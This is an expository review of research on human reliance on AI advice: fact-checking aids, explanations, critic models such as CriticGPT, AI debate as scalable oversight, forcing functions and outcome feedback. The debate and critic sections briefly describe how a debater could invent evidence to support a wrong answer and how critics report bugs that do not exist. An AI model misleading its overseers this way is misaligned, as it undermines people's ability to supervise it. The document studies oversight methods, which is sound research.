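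Jain and colleagues repeated the version with quotations and collected more ratings per sentence. Individuals were right on 75.1% of the doubtful sentences, and the majority answer was right on 84.5%. Using these majority answers, routing was 91.3% accurate over all 1,918 sentences, compared with 89.3% when people had no help.

But the two groups differed in experience. The 89.3% came from the first experiment, while the experiment that produced the 91.3% was open to people who had taken part in earlier ones. In a later round, Jain and colleagues recruited both the aided and the unaided groups from the same pool. By then, unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set.

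| Who answered the 280 doubtful sentences | Accuracy over all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| Nobody (machine alone) | 87.7% |
| People without help, first experiment | 89.3% |
| People with quotations, earlier participants allowed | 91.3% |
| Practised people without help | 90.3% |
| Practised people with quotations | 90.5% |
| Practised people with the full output, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Quotations added only 0.2 points among practised people. Much of the earlier two-point gain may therefore have come from practice, although the later round also had fewer ratings per sentence. The full output with verdict and confidence now lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. This may be because practised people could already find good sources themselves, so quotations helped them little, while a wrong verdict could still mislead them.

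Asking more people was at least as useful as giving them quotations. On the doubtful sentences, quotations raised individual accuracy by six points, and majority voting among people with quotations raised accuracy by nine. An organisation with enough raters might gain more from second and third opinions than from improving what each rater sees on screen.

### Passages, explanations and both sides of the argument

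An earlier study with an older model also found an advantage in showing sources without a verdict. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them false, with one of five kinds of help.

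Some workers saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, while others saw a short explanation in which ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) used the same paragraphs to argue for its verdict. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims.

| Help | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both answers | About 69% | 73% | 56% |
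| Passages and explanation | About 77% | 87% | 43% |

(The two approximate figures are calculated from ChatGPT's accuracy and the columns to their right.)

Average accuracy was almost the same with passages as with explanations, but people with an explanation judged fewer than half the claims correctly when ChatGPT was wrong. They were also faster, taking 1.0 minutes per claim compared with 2.5 for people with passages. The time saved might be worth the extra errors when sorting gossip, but not when checking medical advice.

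Adding the passages to the explanation did not solve the problem. People were still right on only 43% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 54% when they saw the passages alone. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the passages, but seeing the verdict may have changed how they read them.

An experiment with a newer model, GPT-4, supports the same conclusion. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) showed people long answers by GPT-4 and let them research the questions online. People became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, and guidance from GPT-4 on how to do the research did not prevent this. Sources may therefore be much less useful when a fact-checking tool offers them only after announcing its verdict.

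Showing people ChatGPT's arguments for both answers, instead of a one-sided explanation, protected them from its mistakes but removed much of the benefit when it was right. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers, one argument gave his correct rank, fifth, and the other just repeated the claim. Readers without a source had to guess which rank was correct.

In this group, about 42% of the reasons people gave for their choices were about which argument was stronger. Another 27% were about cases where both arguments led to the same answer, because ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the false side. That failure was a useful clue, but a newer model would probably remove it by arguing competently for either side.

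### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

Tim Miller proposed in 2023 that machines should stop recommending answers and instead give people evidence for and against each hypothesis. A hypothesis here is a possible answer in one case, such as "this review is fake", not a general rule about fake reviews. For the hotel review about an anniversary, the unbroken praise would be evidence that the review is fake, and the mention of a particular occasion would be evidence against that.

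The proposal differs from a pair of persuasive arguments because the machine doesn't have to make each side sound convincing. It can show that there is little evidence for one side, and how much each piece of evidence should count. Suppose that 40% of fake reviews and 20% of genuine ones contain only praise, while 30% of fakes and 45% of genuine ones mention a particular occasion. For a review with both features, the praise doubles the odds that it is fake, and the occasion multiplies them by two thirds. If the two features are unrelated and the odds start out even, the final odds are 4 to 3 that the review is fake, a probability of 57%.

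These weights would help readers use statistical signs, which they cannot judge from one review. But a reader who combines all the weights correctly will reach the same verdict as the machine. The design can improve on a verdict only if people add something, such as noticing that a piece of evidence is mistaken or missing.

The fact-checking experiments tested parts of this idea. Jain and colleagues found that quotations helped people, and they see this as support for Miller, since the machine supplied evidence and left the conclusion to people. But the quotations were not sorted by the answer they favoured. The opposing outputs in the same experiment came closer to presenting two sides, and they did not help. People may have stopped reading them, because they were twice as long as any other kind of help and the machine had not been trained to argue for both answers.

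Cohen and colleagues' experiment with law-school questions is more encouraging. ChatGPT-5 wrote notes on all four options, but people also saw the model's verdict.

### A critic that looks for faults

People who evaluate AI output often have to find its mistakes, and another model, acting as a critic, can suggest where to look. This is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Each of the critic's comments is still a claim that something is wrong, even though the critic gives no overall verdict.

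OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, comments on code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes its training. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described them. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the training rewarded CriticGPT for the kind they preferred. Because each piece of code had at least one known bug, the contractors could tell whether a critique had missed it.

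In one test, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are in a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in a folder called "/safedir-old". CriticGPT pointed out this security hole, but it also overstated some lesser problems in the same code, and somebody in a hurry might have spent time on those instead.

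McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs that had been inserted into the code. On a second set of code, with bugs that ChatGPT had made, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 63% of comparisons. But CriticGPT raised more trivial complaints than people did and reported more bugs that didn't exist.

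Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments. They often deleted some and less often added their own, so the machine did most of the searching and people removed its false alarms. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques by people working alone.

The balance between real and invented bugs can also be set in advance. For each piece of code, the program generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

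quality score + λ × number of passages criticised

where the quality score is a model's prediction of how raters would judge the critique. A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and invent more false ones. Raising λ is like lowering a detector's criterion. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would help people most, since that depends on how costly a missed bug is compared with the time spent checking a false one.

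These results concern the quality of critiques, but organisations usually want to know whether critiques help people make better decisions. McAleese and colleagues tested this with programming-competition problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to identify which of two solutions passed all its tests, without running the code. Critiques did not help significantly. The researchers had generated many solutions to find convincing wrong ones but only one critique of each, and the critic often could not find the fault either.

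Another test used ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor checked flawless-rated answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating 6% of the time. Some of the difference arose because CriticGPT picked out worse answers, but its critiques may also have persuaded people.

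In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong AI model answered programming and logic problems, and a weaker one judged whether each answer was correct. Adding a critic improved the judge's decisions in three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct answer, and the judge checked the answers less once the critic had commented, relying on the criticism instead.

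A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest checking, before using a critic, that it is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and that the judge will verify its claims. Five pairs of models are too few to establish this as a general rule, but both checks would also be sensible when the judge is a person. For a code reviewer, the second check could simply be counting how often the reviewer runs the test cases that critiques suggest.

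### Debate between two models

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, usually over several rounds, and a judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the judge. They hoped that, between equally capable debaters, exposing a false argument would be easier than defending it.

The most favourable experiment with people is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The judges answered two-choice questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The debaters, mostly 2023 versions of GPT-4, could read and quote the full story. A program marked each quotation that matched the text, and the judges knew to trust only those.

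For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser whom the researchers had told to defend one answer, which was right half the time. The next table includes two later experiments with the same comparison. It shows accuracy without or before the help, and then with it.

| Experiment | What the arguments rested on | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations from a hidden story | 60% to 78% | 60% to 88% |
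| Rahman and colleagues | Cited sources on COVID-19 | 61.4% to 60.0% | 63.2% to 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Models' arguments about little-known technology | 51.3% to 48.8% | 41.3% to 57.6% |

Khan and colleagues also selected the most persuasive of several candidate arguments at each step. With AI judges, this made debate more accurate, because debaters on the right side improved more than those on the wrong side, but it made the single adviser more misleading. Letting human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy. When the researchers reviewed the judges' mistakes, the most common problem they found was that the debater on the right side had chosen poor quotations.

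The gain was probably so large mainly because the judges could not read the story. The debaters gave them facts they had no other way to learn, and the program guaranteed that the quotations were real. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without that check, a debater could invent a different plot to support the wrong answer. Earlier experiments found no benefit from short debates that did not give judges enough of the text. Judges who can already see all the relevant material have less to gain from debate, and results for AI judges in that situation are mixed.

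### Debate compared with an adviser that chooses its own answer

The single adviser in these experiments is a weak baseline because it is wrong half the time by design, whereas a real assistant gives its best answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports enough detail to estimate how accurate a real assistant would need to be to compete with debate.

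Their 68 judges, half of them with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical, assessed claims about the disease that experts had checked against scientific journal articles. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. In the sessions with a single adviser, judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If an adviser is right with probability p, the expected accuracy is

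0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

This equals debate's 70.1% when p is about 0.70. So an adviser that chose its own side and was right on more than 70% of the claims would have matched debate, provided people treated it the same way. They would probably follow it more often if they knew it was usually right.

Among judges with mainstream views, debate also had the advantage of turning right answers into wrong ones less often, in 8.6% of sessions compared with 22.9% with the adviser. This matters if somebody might deliberately use the machine to mislead, since in a debate an opponent can challenge it.

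In their other experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question a 2023 OpenAI model, and knew that it was usually right. Each person got four questions, and the model's own first answer was right on exactly three of them. Half the people first read the model's arguments for both answers.

| | Accuracy |
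|---|---|
| People before any help | 55% |
| After talking to the model | 69% |
| After reading both arguments and talking to the model | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

The difference in overall accuracy between 69% and 73% was not significant, and neither group beat the model. People who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model's first answer was wrong. The arguments also made people more sceptical of the model in general. On average, the odds they gave its first answer rose about threefold, compared with fivefold for people who had not read the arguments.

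In 72 of the conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model's first answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer when asked again. In 40 others, people got contradictory statements from the model or pieced together the answer from its replies to different questions. A tool could make this easier by asking the model the same question in several ways and showing where its answers conflict.

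*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs, using a newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the participants started with a false belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while a single adviser had no significant effect.

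The improvement may look larger than it is because the debate group started below chance, at 41.3%. If debate had only made people so unsure that they guessed, their accuracy would still have risen to 50%. The percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate group, and in a group that size 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The people with a single adviser started at 51.3%, so guessing would not have raised their accuracy.

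Combining several people's answers after a debate and giving more weight to the confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy. As with Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers, counting independent votes helped more than giving each person more to read.

### What researchers are trying to establish in 2026

Most recent research on debate and criticism replaces the human judge with an AI model, because this is cheaper and faster. Carro and colleagues found that when AI judges had no instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. A format that helps one AI judge may not help another, so results from AI judges may not hold for people, who differ from both models.

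The best format may also depend on how capable the judge is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step towards a shared answer. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest AI judge by 6.3% on average and slightly hurt two stronger ones. People who know little about a subject might also find it easier to check an agreed chain of steps than to judge a debate, but this needs to be tested with people. Two copies of the same model may also agree on the same mistake.

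Sampura Research, a new nonprofit in London, wants to include people in these experiments again. Researchers who left Google DeepMind founded it with an initial $11 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. They plan to spend the first six months building better "judges", meaning people, AI models or combinations of the two that assess whether an AI system behaves correctly and as people want. They intend to compare judges on a public leaderboard covering many kinds of task, and later to study how AI companies could use the best ones in training, testing and monitoring.

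They are betting that people will keep some strengths over AI models for many years, and that AI developers make too little use of those strengths. In Jain and colleagues' study, for example, people did better than the machine on the sentences where its confidence was lowest, but that machine was built on a 2024 model. Repeating the comparison with a current model would show whether people still have this advantage.

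The leaderboard will also need reliable correct answers to score against. That is manageable for facts about strawberries, but much harder for questions on which careful people may disagree, such as whether a chatbot is making a lonely user too dependent on it. A judge that scores well on such a question might only have learned the labellers' opinions. As AI systems improve, fewer experts will be able to spot their mistakes, so researchers may find it hardest to test this kind of help on the tasks where people need it most.

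## Why people follow wrong advice and ignore right advice

People who see a machine's verdict often follow it when it is wrong, even with the sources in front of them, and sometimes reject it when it is right. Researchers have proposed several causes, which call for different remedies. Some readers have no reason to look at the explanation, so improving it won't help them. Others cannot tell a good reason from a bad one, even when offered a bonus. An organisation can often find out which cause applies by changing one thing, such as the pay or the explanation, and counting the mistakes again.

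### When checking costs more than it is worth

Suppose a verdict is wrong with probability p, a check would catch and correct the error with probability q, and the error would cost C. If checking takes effort worth E, it pays only when

p × q × C > E

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people make roughly this comparison without consciously working it out. They tested the idea in five experiments, in which 731 people chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated machine suggested an exit and was usually right on 80% of the mazes. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the machine's path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

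| Change | Effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| Maze grows from 10 × 10 to 25 × 25 squares, suggestion only | More often |
| Drawn path added, 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 maze | No detectable change |
| Drawn path added, 50 × 50 maze | Less often |
| Written directions ("left, up, right...") replace the drawn path | More often |
| Drawn path turns blue after it crosses a wall | Never (only 15 people) |
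| Bonus for a right answer rises from 1 cent to 50 cents | Less often |

The inequality shows why the bonus might matter. Participants in most of the experiments earned $4 for about 20 minutes, or a third of a cent per second. If one suggestion in five is wrong and a check always corrects it, a check earns 0.2 cents on average with the small bonus and 10 cents with the large one. At that rate, the small bonus justifies less than a second of checking and the large one 30 seconds. People did not strictly follow this calculation, and some said they enjoyed the mazes.

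Benefits other than money can have the same effect. *Check the box!*, a paper on automated personnel selection, cites flight simulations in which people were less likely to accept automated advice too readily (automation bias) when they were responsible for the accuracy of their decisions. Adding a second crew member did not reduce this bias.

The maze results may not carry over to most detection tasks, because anyone who followed the drawn path could see every error. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a paper on decision support for pilots, questions how often real applications meet the conditions under which explanations reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves point out that reading an explanation can take as much effort as doing the task, and suggest this is one reason written arguments did not help people with law-school questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

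If people follow wrong advice because they don't make the effort to check it, they should catch more errors when right answers pay more or checking takes less work. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, people who saw the machine's reasoning still followed its wrong verdicts when offered a bonus, so lack of effort was probably not the main cause there.

Following a machine without checking can also be the best policy. If the errors of the workers and the machine in Lai and Tan's hotel experiment were unrelated, workers who replaced all the machine's labels with their own would correct about 7% of the labels and make about 43% wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, would call it appropriate for these workers to rely on the machine even when its answer turned out to be wrong, because the machine was more likely to be right than they were.

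### When the explanation cannot be checked

Even a reader who is willing to make the effort needs a way to check the machine's answer. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer, and that this matters more than whether the explanation faithfully describes how the machine reached it.

| Question and explanation | What the reader can establish | What remains open |
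|---|---|---|
| Is there a way out of this maze? A drawn path | There is, if the path crosses no wall | Whether another route exists, if it does |
| Which of three exits is nearest? A path to one of them | The length of that path | Whether another exit is nearer |
| Where was Einstein born? A marked sentence from a trusted source | The answer | Very little |
| Is this film review positive? Marked praise at the start | The review contains some praise | What the rest of the review says |
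| Does this scan show lung cancer? A heatmap | Whether the evidence came from inside the lung | Whether the marked spot is cancer |

The same format can therefore be useful for one question and nearly useless for another. For example, readers can use marked text to determine where Einstein was born, but not what a reviewer thought of a film.

A heatmap that highlights something outside the lung is a useful warning. But the model's diagnosis may still be right, and the doctor now has to make a diagnosis from scratch, so the explanation has saved no time. Wrong answers also often come with plausible explanations. For some questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, no explanation lets anyone verify the answer when the decision is made.

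Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the machine's verdict, people working with the machine did better than either people or the machine alone. In 21 of the other 24, people working with the machine did not do better. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only a verdict and a confidence score. Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the studies' results were already known, which makes such a neat pattern easier to obtain.

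If people still cannot find the machine's errors when given more time and pay, the explanation is hard to verify. The remedy is to change what the explanation contains, for instance by quoting the relevant sentence from a source instead of summarizing the source.

### When people have no view of their own

Even a good clue doesn't help someone who doesn't recognise it. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people, most with machine learning experience, to think aloud as they used a machine's advice. Half judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed people's professions from their biographies.

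Each participant judged 16 cases alone and then judged them again with the machine's verdict and an explanation of it. The verdict was right in ten cases. For half the cases, the explanation showed how much each feature or word had counted toward the verdict. For the other half, it showed two similar people from the machine's training data, with the machine's answer and the true answer for each.

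People overrode the machine when they already had a firm view, when the explanation conflicted with something they knew, or when they saw a sign that the machine was unreliable. One participant who knew something about truck driving ignored the machine's prediction about a driver's income. People with only a weak view tended to follow the machine unless they found something wrong with the explanation.

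The next table combines both tasks and shows how often people's final answers were right.

| Person's first answer | Machine's verdict | With feature weights | With similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 of 47 | 10 of 40 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 of 35 | 26 of 42 |
| Right | Right | 89 of 95 | 88 of 88 |

People who were shown similar examples were right 71% of the time overall, compared with about 61% when they worked alone and 62.5% for the machine. Showing people feature weights gave no significant gain. When the machine was wrong, people shown feature weights abandoned 18 of the 31 answers they had first got right, though some might have changed their minds on a second attempt anyway.

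When the machine was wrong, examples helped mostly by showing that it had also been wrong about similar people, a warning that took little knowledge to use. The machine had been wrong about both examples in 23 of the 78 judgements where its verdict was wrong, and participants got 20 of those 23 right, but only 14 of the other 55. It was never wrong about both examples when its verdict was right. The numbers are small, but showing the machine's record on the most similar past cases is easy to try elsewhere.

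These results count against the strictest version of Fok and Weld's argument, since knowing what two similar people earn doesn't prove what a third earns. But Chen and colleagues had no group that saw only the verdict, so people might have done equally well without the examples.

When lack of knowledge causes people to follow wrong advice, those who know the subject catch more errors than novices who see the same screen. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, for example, the most experienced mammogram readers were right most often when the suggestion was wrong.

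### When any reason persuades

People sometimes follow wrong advice even when they disagree with the explanation for it. In ten biography cases, Chen and colleagues saw people who were shown highlighted words as an explanation give up a right answer for the machine's wrong verdict. In three cases, they agreed with the explanation, and in another three, they admitted that their own view was weak. In the other four, they disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the verdict anyway.

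The mere presence of an explanation may persuade people. Fok and Weld cite earlier work in which explanations raised trust regardless of their quality. Lai and Tan's randomly highlighted words test this directly, because they carried no information about the review but still made workers agree with the machine more often. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models, cites a finding by Steyvers and colleagues that explanations make users overestimate how often a model's answers are right.

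The maze experiment is evidence against the idea that any explanation makes advice more persuasive. The written directions were so hard to use that they didn't reduce over-reliance, but people who had them accepted no more wrong suggestions than people who saw no explanation. This may be because people in a maze know what would prove a suggestion right, whereas people judging hotel reviews had little idea what a fake one looked like and took the highlighting as a sign that the machine could detect one.

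A designer can test whether an explanation's content persuades people by swapping the explanation for an irrelevant one of the same length and style. If people follow the machine's verdict just as often, the content is not persuading them.

### Too much confidence in oneself, too little in the machine

People often reject right advice because they are sure of a wrong answer. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, participants who had first answered wrongly ended up wrong in 26 of the 77 cases where the machine was right. Most of them said the verdict conflicted with their intuition. Showing people similar examples protected them better from wrong verdicts, but seems to have made them slightly less likely to accept right ones.

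Expertise can make people more likely to misjudge advice. In the trivia tournament run by Gor and colleagues, experienced players failed to benefit from a right suggestion in 3.9% of opportunities and gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7%. Each team had two AI teammates. When one of them agreed with the team's wrong answer, under-reliance on the other's right answer rose to 64.5%, and the strongest teams were particularly susceptible. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question made players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

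*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists two possible causes of under-reliance: people's belief that they can decide without advice, and algorithm aversion, a tendency to regard a machine's advice as inferior. One glaring mistake can cause algorithm aversion. During the tournament, a question began with a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, and an AI teammate answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and the team immediately silenced the AI for the rest of the game.

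This reaction was unusual in the tournament. Teams silenced an AI too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%. But when they were early, they were early by almost ten questions in a game of 20, so each early silencing did more harm than a late one.

Records of people's decisions can show whether they reject right advice because they are overconfident or because they have lost trust in the machine. Overconfident people reject it from the first case onwards, most often when they are surest of themselves. People who have lost trust start rejecting it after a particular error. Showing them the machine's results over many cases might restore some of that trust, if the results are good enough to justify it.

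### Why people ignore alarms for rare targets

A machine can also lose people's trust through many ordinary false alarms, which are hard to avoid when the target is rare.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and a machine flags 90% of the frauds and 5% of the genuine payments. It raises 90 correct flags and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are right. An analyst who checks 40 flags has about an even chance of finding no fraud, and one who finds none may reasonably conclude that the flags are worthless.

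The inequality for checking also applies here, with p now being the chance that a flag is right. If a check costs €2.50 in analyst time and confirms 80% of real frauds, it is worth doing only when the fraud would cost more than about €177. It is therefore sensible to ignore flags on small payments, but analysts who get used to doing so may also ignore flags on large ones.

One remedy is to raise the machine's criterion for flagging a payment. With the same sensitivity, a machine that flagged only 0.5% of genuine payments would catch about 64% of the frauds. About one in nine of its 564 flags would be right. Analysts who checked all of these flags would examine 64 frauds, compared with 45 if they checked a random half of the first machine's flags, even though the first machine caught more frauds.

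The stricter machine leaves 36 frauds unflagged, and an analyst who assumes unflagged payments are safe will miss them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes omission errors like these, where people fail to act because the machine did not prompt them, from commission errors, where they follow wrong advice despite contrary information. Analysts who see only flagged payments cannot correct omission errors, so someone also needs to check a random sample of the rest.

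### Making people judge first or wait

The best-known remedy for over-reliance is the cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions. People had to give their own answer before they saw the machine's, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

The 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and then the best replacement for it. A simulated machine recognised the right ingredient in 75% of meals. The comparison groups saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and one version added a warning when the machine's confidence was low.

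| | No machine | Advice shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, machine wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

When the machine was wrong, forcing people to think raised their accuracy more than threefold, but they still did much worse than people who had no machine. The three versions did not differ significantly.

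Overall accuracy hardly changed. The totals imply that people with a forcing function picked the right ingredient in about 67% of the meals where the machine was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. Since the machine was right three times as often as it was wrong, this small loss cancelled most of the gain on meals where it was wrong. A forcing function is therefore most useful when the errors it prevents do more harm than the errors it causes.

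The evidence that people dislike forcing functions is weaker than the method's reputation suggests. When participants rated how much they would like to use the system frequently, the forcing versions scored 3.62 out of 5 and immediate advice scored 3.78, but the difference was not significant. They did rate the forcing versions as more complex. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the machine was wrong.

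Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing functions mainly helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. When the machine was wrong, these people chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with a forcing function, compared with 2% without one. For people with a low need for cognition, the figures were 6% and 3%, which was not a significant difference. But both groups improved by a similar amount at the easier task of choosing the right ingredient.

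Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three such methods failed to reduce the influence of biased advice on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The methods failed particularly among those with a low need for cognition. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), making people write their own response before they saw the machine's did not limit the harm from the machine's errors, and people relied on the machine more when they no longer had to write first. The paper recommends making people answer first only when the machine's confidence is low.

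Methods other than forcing functions have also had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and classified the effects of the methods tested as positive in seven, negative in five and absent or unclear in six. Only two of the 22 studies tested experts in the subject or experienced AI users.

Another way to keep people thinking is to show them only part of the machine's solution. *AI Watchdog* cites a test in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw partial solutions than when they saw no explanation, but complete solutions worked better still. This makes sense if people need to verify the answer, because the mistake may be in a missing step. When Vasconcelos and colleagues drew the path only as far as the error, where it crossed a wall, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when they saw no path. A designer can stop an explanation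 at the error only when the program can find the error itself.

### Whether long experiments create the problem

Participants in these experiments often judge 20 to 50 similar cases in a row for modest pay, so they may follow the machine out of boredom. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, where 47 participants each guessed the professions of 50 people from their biographies. The machine was wrong once in every five cases. Some participants did all 50 in one sitting, and others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart.

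In the single sitting, the share of people who accepted the wrong verdicts rose by about 13 percentage points over the series, and the average time per case fell from about 24 seconds to 10. This looks like boredom, but people may also have come to trust the machine more as they got used to it.

Short sessions did not clearly solve the problem. People who worked in short sessions accepted at least as many wrong verdicts overall, and some complained about the number of sessions, so the design may have replaced one annoyance with another. Zhang and colleagues could easily have missed a real difference, because each version of the experiment had about 12 people.

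Boredom cannot explain all the over-reliance, because nearly half of the participants in the single sitting accepted wrong verdicts even at the start. But motivation probably matters, since the trivia players, who were competing at something they enjoyed, seldom gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion. Laboratory studies may therefore overstate how much a doctor with one puzzling patient would over-rely on advice, but baggage screeners and content moderators judge long series of dull cases, as the participants did. Their employers can look for the same pattern by mixing in cases with known answers and comparing how often people accept wrong verdicts early and late in a shift.

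## Training people and giving them feedback

People who cannot tell a good reason from a bad one may learn to do so if someone tells them afterwards whether the verdict was right. Most experiments on explanations gave participants no chance to learn this way.

### Explanations with and without the right answers

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues and recorded which experiments told participants the right answers. Those that did nearly always gave the answer after each case. The table shows how human–machine teams performed relative to the better of the person or the machine alone, measured as Hedges' g with 95% intervals.

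| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

Teams with explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of the person or the machine working alone. Teams with both tended to do better, although the interval includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made little difference.

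Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help teams only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the machine is. The evidence is too limited to establish this. Only 24 of the 370 results came from people who had both explanations and feedback, and those 24 came from at most five papers. No experiment randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not.

The experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways. In one of the five papers, Bansal and colleagues chose items on which the machine was about as accurate as people, which makes it easier for a person and machine together to do better than either alone. Their teams did so even without explanations. Berger and colleagues checked each factor from the original meta-analysis and found that the direction of the pattern held, but five papers are too few to adjust reliably for such factors.

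### What people can learn from the answers

If people find out the right answers, they can learn how often the machine is right and how often they are. They can also learn from the explanations, because some reasons may accompany wrong verdicts more often than others.

Suppose a machine judges hotel reviews and is right 80% of the time. It highlights the word "my" in a third of the reviews, and it is right on only 60% of those, compared with 90% of the rest. In 30 reviews, a reader would typically see four errors among the ten with "my" highlighted and two among the other 20. If the highlighting had nothing to do with errors, a split at least that uneven would still happen about one time in 13. So a reader who kept a careful tally through a typical experiment would have reason to suspect a link by the end, but not strong evidence of one. Overruling the machine on the highlighted reviews would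 also help only if the reader could judge them with better than 60% accuracy.

Most researchers report average accuracy over the whole experiment, which hides any improvement towards the end. In three studies with data on each case, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better-performing machine only when they had informative signals.

### When the truth arrives late or never

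Learning of this kind needs accurate, prompt feedback, which many detection jobs lack. An interviewer who disbelieves a witness may never find out whether the witness was lying. Aamodt and Custer found that detectives were no better than students at catching lies, and the lack of feedback is one plausible reason.

In fraud detection, an analyst may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until weeks later, when a customer notices a payment they did not make. By then the analyst will have forgotten the machine's output for that payment. The feedback is also one-sided, because the analyst may never learn whether a refused payment was fraudulent or genuine. Suppose an analyst approves ten frauds and refuses 30 genuine payments. The analyst will probably hear about the ten frauds but about few of the 30 refusals, and may respond by refusing even more payments.

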